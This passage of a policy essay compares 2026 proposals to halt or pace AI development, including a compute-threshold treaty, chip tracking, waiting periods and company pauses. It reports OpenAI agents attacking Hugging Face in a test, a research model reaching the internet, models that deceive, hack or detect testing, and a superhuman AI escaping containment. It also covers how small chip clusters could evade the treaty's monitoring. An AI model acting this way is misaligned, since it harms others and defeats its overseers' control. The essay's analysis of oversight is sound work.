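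| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and, for a time, other advanced AI | AI that surpasses people across domains or could destroy humanity | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department can refuse to approve public deployment |
| Five principles for legislation | How fast capability rises, and the use of new models to build the next ones | Capability thresholds, and a waiting period for each new model | Evaluators inside companies, government agencies, licensed testers | A block on training or deployment |
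| Limits relative to people | How capable superintelligence may become | Possibly a score for predicting text; no figure yet | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

### Bans on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a goal and leaves the method to others. Nobody could enforce it as written, because it gives inspectors no way to tell a project building superintelligence from one building a better coding assistant.

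The Sanders–Casar bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, a company would have to send the department its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The early check matters because a check just before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test.

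Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Current models can already deceive people, at least in experiments, so the ban, read literally, would cover much of what the power company might want to buy, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. Much of the ban's scope would depend on how the department defined deception.

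The bill faces strong opposition. In the week Sanders and Casar announced it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to negotiate such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

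*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) aims more broadly to keep humans in charge of AI. That aim could justify limiting both AI development and the authority given to AI, since people can lose control by building something they cannot control or by handing it too many decisions. The endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt. Steinhauser's group also endorsed the declaration, so an endorsement does not imply support for a ban like the one in the bill.

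### A treaty that counts calculations

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI can do, but they chose to limit compute because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training a model, while nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Models that existed before the treaty could get up to 10²³ operations of further training. Training a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train freely. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses that need more study.

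The ban would apply to models of a size that companies were already building in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models were above the threshold. People could keep using these models, so the power company could keep its current agent, but its supplier could not train a much more capable general one. The company might still get a better program for balancing loads, because the draft allows exceptions for narrow, safe uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

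Before training a model in the monitored range, a developer would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer was using only methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. The inspectors could not take data away, but a Chinese official would still examine an American company's training code, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information might leak.

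The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The treaty would have to include other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

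The draft's first responses to countries that refuse to join or break the rules are diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt an AI project. Members could disable chips more easily if they were kept in a few known places. The phrase "other means" leaves room for forceful action, and a government that doubts the danger of superintelligence might see that as a greater threat than the AI.

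The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development.

### Finding the chips

Whether inspectors could enforce a compute threshold depends on how many chips a developer needs to cross it. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. Then 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the time they need to reach the ban is

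10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about seven hours. With 8-bit numbers, which these chips handle twice as fast, and somewhat better efficiency, they could reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days.

The draft therefore limits unmonitored groups of chips as well as training runs. Outside declared sites, nobody could keep or connect chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hobbyist is unlikely to own that many. Under the more efficient assumptions, someone secretly training a model on 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

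Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every larger group of chips on its territory, put it in a declared site and submit a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to where they are installed. This is feasible because a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced AI chips. Taiwan could not easily sign as a state, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections under a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues would copy that arrangement.

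Chips that companies bought before the treaty would be harder to track. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The uncertainty about 1,000 matters because someone could use that many chips to break the ban within a month. With cooling, 1,000 H100s draw roughly a megawatt, which a power company might mistake for the demand of a small factory.

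Governments could also examine sales records, question technicians who build data centres, reward whistleblowers and request *challenge inspections* of suspected sites. A cheat would have to keep the chips, the electricity bills and the staff secret for the whole training run, and any of the staff might talk.

Inspectors at a declared site would know where the chips were but would still have to find out how people were using them, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers during the day and train a new one at night. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. They estimate that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips, which might later report how the chips were being used, need another two to five years of development.

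Arms control gives some reason to think that limits on AI chips could be checked. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them. A chip treaty might similarly have to exempt small groups of chips, even if they became dangerous.

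### Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Small groups of chips could become dangerous because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. The following table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train in the treaty's first year, and assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

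| Years later | Operations needed for an equally capable model | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 26 hours | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 hours | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 hours | 7 days |

By the fifth year, a small firm with 16 chips could train such a model in a week without telling anyone or breaking any of the treaty's compute limits. If algorithms improved at twice the historical rate, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year and drop below the monitoring threshold in a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, which is roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

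The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the thresholds. Its director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

Their answer is to restrict research into better training methods as well, which they concede is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. But this research is much easier to hide than a data centre, because a researcher can make progress on a whiteboard. This is probably the weakest part of the verification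 scheme, yet the compute thresholds would not stay effective for long without the research restrictions.

A training threshold also misses improvements that come from running a model differently. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which uses compute after training. The draft mostly doesn't restrict this. Scher and colleagues warn that if anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They wrote in 2025 that their plan would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. That is less certain now, because METR found in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up, partly due to AI.

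### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project sets out a slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In July 2026, staff of the frontier developers published a letter in favour of pacing, which had 1,134 signatories according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, explained that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that reading, pacing would limit how much AI progress speeds up, without slowing it below its July rate. Another commenter in the same post liked the idea of a speed limit but had "no idea" how anyone would measure it.

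Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. In the first of his three steps, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

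Anthropic has committed to this step and begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, advocated similar steps across the industry. A company that refused to let evaluators in would lose some goodwill but would not break the law.

The other two steps depend on other people. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In the second, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify what the other was doing.

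The five principles of November would turn parts of this plan into law. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that government agencies or testers they license would have to test models. Under the pacing principle, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In June, Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying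 the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei would make developers wait after finishing a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time. Noah Smith, an economist who introduced a series of essays by the think tank Institute for Progress, thinks the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

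Suppose a developer takes 110 days to build each model with the help of the one before. A 14-day wait would make each cycle at most 13% longer, while a 90-day wait would make it up to 82% longer. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model in the meantime. The wait would matter more if AI research became very fast, because it would limit a company to 26 generations of models a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

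Outsiders could hardly detect a breach of the waiting period, since the breach might consist only of an engineer asking the new model to fix some training code. An evaluator embedded in the company, with an employee's access, might find the request in its records. A waiting period would therefore depend on embedded evaluators much more than a ban on large data centres would.

Others object to who is making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Casar says that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Amodei's call for legislation partly answers these objections, although a company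 that helps write the thresholds may still choose ones that suit its own models.

### A limit measured against people

Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They say OpenAI would rather give up on superintelligence than build one that took control of the future away from people.

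Constantin reports that they suggest *perplexity* as a shared measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. For a text of N words, where the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

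Perplexity is easy to measure, and unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms. But it does not measure what an agent can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or running a power grid without making it better at predicting text. Developers' scores would also be comparable only if they all used the same text and kept it out of their training data. A limit "relative to people" would require a way to convert a perplexity score into a comparison with human ability.

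Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. They say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve is still a limit, but it is a fair description of the proposal until someone sets a numerical limit and names who would check compliance.

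### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work twice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that on 18 August, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman later said that this second pause significantly harmed the company's competitive position.

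OpenAI has since begun running its frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to search continually for weaknesses in the containment. The company must review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It has also introduced *safety cases*, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

Amodei says Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move more staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to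 improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These pauses were far narrower than the halt in the draft treaty. They lasted weeks, each covered one company, and competitors could keep training. The pauses still show that a frontier developer can stop its most important work and start again, and OpenAI has since made stopping easier. A central system can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An evaluator inside the company could check this by giving the order and timing the cutoff.

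## Would a halt or slowdown make AI safer?

Many people who fear AI think a halt could increase the danger. In September 2023 the EA Forum hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the participants could not agree on what a pause would be, whether it was possible or whether it would help. The organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause requested in the open letter that March. The objections participants raised are still the main ones, but there is now more evidence about several of them.

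### What would people do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of that year. Those models could not act as coherent agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Today's models do cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

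The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It does not believe researchers are close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research.

The two estimates may be about different problems. Anthropic's AI agents reduced ten measurable alignment failures within days, so a year could bring much progress on failures of that kind. Nobody has a similar record on problems without a clear score, such as supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor, so there is little basis for saying whether two or ten years would be enough for those.

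Current proposals would gain much less time than either side wants. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay from requiring developers to wait between finishing a model and using it for AI research. If every developer waited 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a main training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They suggest that Amodei would have to get most of the year or two he wants from other parts of his plan,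 such as blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up.

The timing of a pause also matters. Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to save it for just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "surgical pause" and points out that nobody may know when that moment has come. Models that can tell when they are being tested make it harder to know. Governments also need time to pass laws, negotiate and register chips, so a pause planned for the last minute may start too late. But a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would do more good.

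Some people would use the time to prepare institutions as well as to do research. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, wanted a regulator that would monitor the most capable models for danger. One version of his idea would pause development only until that regulator was ready. A utility could use that time to separate its control network from its office network, which requires no progress in alignment.

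The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that AI improving its own software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the paper is right, alignment research has no deadline to meet, so a halt would gain little.

### Would rivals overtake?

American companies have a short lead over China's. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. That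 could be consistent with a lag of several months, because models released months apart can get similar scores on a test that is easy for both.

A simple calculation shows how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose it leads by L months and slows to a fraction f of its former speed, while China carries on as before. China draws level after

L ÷ (1 − f) months.

If American developers have an eight-month lead and halt completely, China catches up in eight months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in 16 months, during which they make the progress they would otherwise have made in eight. Either way, they gain eight months compared with working at full speed. Developers who slow down alone can gain no more time than the length of their lead before they lose it.

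An American halt might slow China's AI development or speed it up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of "distilling" Anthropic's work, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer that relies on this would slow down if American companies stopped producing better models to copy. But China's government might respond to a halt by spending more on AI to get ahead.

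Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He does want a slowdown of a year or two, but that is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so his plan needs a longer lead or China's cooperation. He wants to extend the lead by keeping export controls on chips, and to gain China's cooperation by negotiating with Beijing about safety.

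Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei, in a September essay, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan. Chip controls may lengthen America's lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to see an American proposal for a slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind.

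The AI Futures Project would pause AI development first and negotiate afterwards. It thinks safety requires many years, and it sees no way to get that much time from a lead of several months without an international agreement. An early pause would keep the danger from growing during the talks, and would show China that the United States was serious, because American companies would be giving something up. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the project would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

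Pausing nuclear tests while negotiating a ban has both failed and succeeded. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 without a treaty. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and the three countries signed a partial ban less than two months later. By then they had been negotiating for years, and each could detect the others' explosions in the atmosphere. An AI pause would have to work with a lead of several months and much poorer means of detection.

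It is also debatable how bad it would be for China to catch up with the United States. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

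That last point gives both governments a reason to agree. If each believed that a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, neither would expect to gain by building one first. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). The Internet Governance Project quotes Anthropic as writing earlier in 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option of a slowdown or a short pause. That is compatible with Amodei's view that nobody can use the option yet.

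### Would AI jump ahead when the halt ended?

During a halt, chip makers might keep producing faster chips, and researchers might keep finding better ways to train models. Developers could then use all of these improvements at once when the halt ended. This stored-up potential is called an *overhang*. Astral Codex Ten explains that it worries people who would otherwise welcome a delay, because developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems when AI improves gradually, but a sudden jump would leave them with an AI far more powerful than any they had studied.

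The size of the jump after a halt depends on what the halt covers. The table assumes that the largest group of chips a developer can afford doubles in computing power each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. It shows how much larger the first training run after a two-year halt could be than the last one before it, measured by the compute each would need with pre-halt methods.

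| What continues during the halt | Possible increase in the first run |
| --- | --- |
| Chip production and research on methods | 36 times (4 × 9) |
| Research on methods only | 9 times |
| Chip production only | 4 times |
| Neither | None |

The overhang argument is strongest against a halt that only limits the size of training runs. Even such a halt might reduce chip orders if it lasted for years, because companies buy chips partly to train larger models. Chip makers might then cancel new factories. A short halt might hardly affect chip production, because companies would still want chips to run the models they already had.

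Governments could also lift a halt in steps. If the largest permitted training run started at the old limit and doubled every three months, developers would need almost 16 months to use up a 36-fold overhang. Governments could halt development again if a model behaved badly during that time.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) doubts that governments would have the patience to lift a halt gradually. If countries outside the agreement began to catch up, those inside would face growing pressure to lift the halt quickly. She also expects chips to become cheaper and smaller, which would make the halt harder to enforce the longer it lasted. Her argument implies that avoiding a sudden jump in capabilities when a halt ends (the overhang problem) depends partly on getting enough countries, including China, to join. A slowdown that allows some progress each year would leave a smaller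 jump at the end.

Belrose's other main objection was that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought much of the theory written before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. A halt only on training more capable models would still let researchers study existing ones, which Amodei now describes as an almost endless source of insight. In a long halt, researchers might eventually learn all they can from these models, but nobody has shown that this would happen within a few years.

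### What does delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, a halt would let many people die whom it might have saved. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, and the patient may do best to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

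He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If a successful launch kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

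Few people want to wait forever, so the more useful question is whether to wait another year. With 40 years left on average, roughly 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose a year of research cuts the risk of the launch by a share r. The chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch is then

0.975 × (1 − x × (1 − r)).

The last column of the table gives the best delay according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which uses a fuller version of the same calculation.

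| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in that risk | Survive if launched now | Survive if launched in a year | Best delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | None | 80% | 78% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 8 months |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 54% | 9.4 years |

Delaying the launch of an AI is worthwhile when the launch is dangerous and research is making it safer. If research isn't making it safer, people die during the delay for no benefit. On these assumptions, Bostrom would launch immediately even if the risk were 95%.

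He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to build a highly capable AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pause would come later and be shorter than the one the AI Futures Project wants.

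Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but counting them could reverse the answer. Bostrom's own 2003 paper showed that if future people count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile as long as they make extinction less likely. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

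Haggstrom is right that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. That standard would also justify killing 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% each lived 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom warns that his calculations do not by themselves imply any policy, but they do show that delay does harm, especially to people who are old or ill. Exemptions for narrow medical AI would reduce that harm, though perhaps not by much if only a superintelligence could reverse ageing.

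Delay would also prolong other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that waiting tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, such as engineered diseases, and tends to increase it otherwise. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over the century, a five-year halt would add about 3.4% of risk from other dangers. To offset that, the halt would have to lower the AI risk from 20% to about 17%. Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations to become critical, so the added risk would be lower. He concludes that short, carefully designed pauses could be worthwhile.

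### Would enforcement concentrate power?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient to AI instead of restricting who may build it. Restrictions have to become more intrusive as training becomes cheaper. They also concentrate power in a few companies and could leave many organisations dependent on the same few models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it everywhere it was used. And if the restrictions fail, society will have had little practice in defending itself.

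Restrictions on access don't last long, which supports their case. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have been an average of only four months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A power company therefore has only a few months to prepare for attackers using abilities that only a handful of developers have today. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, and the institute warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

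The same figures also support slowing frontier development. If the most capable models improve more slowly, the models that anyone can download probably will too, and defenders will have longer to prepare. Replacing old control equipment can take a utility years, however fast AI improves. Relying on resilience also assumes that society can recover from a failure, which is reasonable for a blackout or a stolen database but not for a superintelligence that people cannot switch off.

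A race also concentrates power. Karpf calls the present situation, in which a few largely unregulated companies compete for customers and investors, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A halt that applied equally to all frontier developers would hold back the most powerful companies first, while a licensing system that let two of them continue would favor those two. A policy's effect on the concentration of power therefore depends more on its design than on whether it restricts anyone.

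Bostrom lists several ways enforcement could still go wrong. Governments might build a strong apparatus of control and keep it. They might exempt national security, which would move AI work from companies into the armed forces, with less public scrutiny. Or a temporary halt might become permanent. Alexander thinks the fear of dictatorship is exaggerated, because treaties usually fail by being too weak, and voters would turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. He worries more that a halt would become permanent, and points out that California, without being a police state, has made it very hard to build houses.

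The danger of enforcing a halt depends on which computers inspectors have to monitor. They can monitor a few hundred large data centres without entering anybody's home. A very long halt might eventually require monitoring home computers too, which would mean watching everyone. A halt of a few years avoids most of this problem, but one lasting decades probably cannot.

### Have people held back other technologies?

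Several earlier restraints worked at least in part. They differed in how many people had to cooperate and how easily others could check.

| Restraint | Who had to hold back | How easily others could check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, 1974–75 | A small field of biologists, mostly on public grants | Fairly easily, through grant conditions and published results | Scientists paused some experiments for months, then met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules |
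| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, from 1963 | Three countries at first | Easily, from the explosions and fallout | The three moved their tests underground; France and China did not join and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 |
| Cloning of human beings, from the late 1990s | Any well-equipped fertility laboratory | Poorly before a birth, easily after | Many countries banned it, and nobody has confirmed a birth |
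| Large AI training runs | A few frontier developers now, more as costs fall | Fairly easily for big data centres, poorly for research on methods | Only brief pauses by single companies so far |

On these two features alone, a halt on large training runs looks more promising than the ban on human cloning did, but it would have to overcome stronger incentives than any restraint in the table. Frontier developers would give up enormous profits, and governments might give up a military advantage. By contrast, hardly anyone had much to gain from cloning a person, and many people found the idea repellent. The biologists at Asilomar gave up little because they could soon resume their work under safety rules, and the nuclear powers could go on testing and improving their weapons underground.

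A restraint can be useful even if it sometimes fails. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The taboo did not stop him, but few have followed. Restraints on superintelligence might be different, because a single violation could cause a catastrophe. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons as a sign that an AI pause was impossible. Manheim replied that more states would have nuclear weapons without treaties, though he later conceded that a full moratorium on AI would be harder than he had argued.

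A critic commenting on Belrose's essay proposed starting with steps that don't require a pause. Governments could monitor compute, enforce existing laws against AI companies and commit to building an international system. These steps would make a later halt easier to verify, and would be useful even without one.

### What limits on authority would still have to do

A halt on training would leave every existing model running. Attackers could still use the models they had already downloaded, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using abilities that models already have. A power company would still need to limit its own agent's permissions narrowly and keep its most dangerous equipment physically separate.

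A halt might even increase the need for limits on AI's authority. If no better model were on the way, companies that had been waiting for one would have less reason to delay using AI, and AI suppliers could grow only by finding more uses for the models they had. People could therefore give AI more authority even though its capability had stopped rising.

Limits on authority should also work better during a halt. A company that tried out an agent for a year could keep using the same agent, so the agent's record would still be relevant. Engineers could learn how it fails and adjust its permissions, and regulators could write rules for systems that would still be in use when the rules took effect.

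Bostrom's plan would require developers to set strict limits on the AI themselves. They would build a superhuman AI, then hold it back for months or years while they studied it. During that time, they would have to keep it from reaching outside computers or persuading staff to help it, without yet knowing whether they had aligned it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could not reliably contain much weaker agents.
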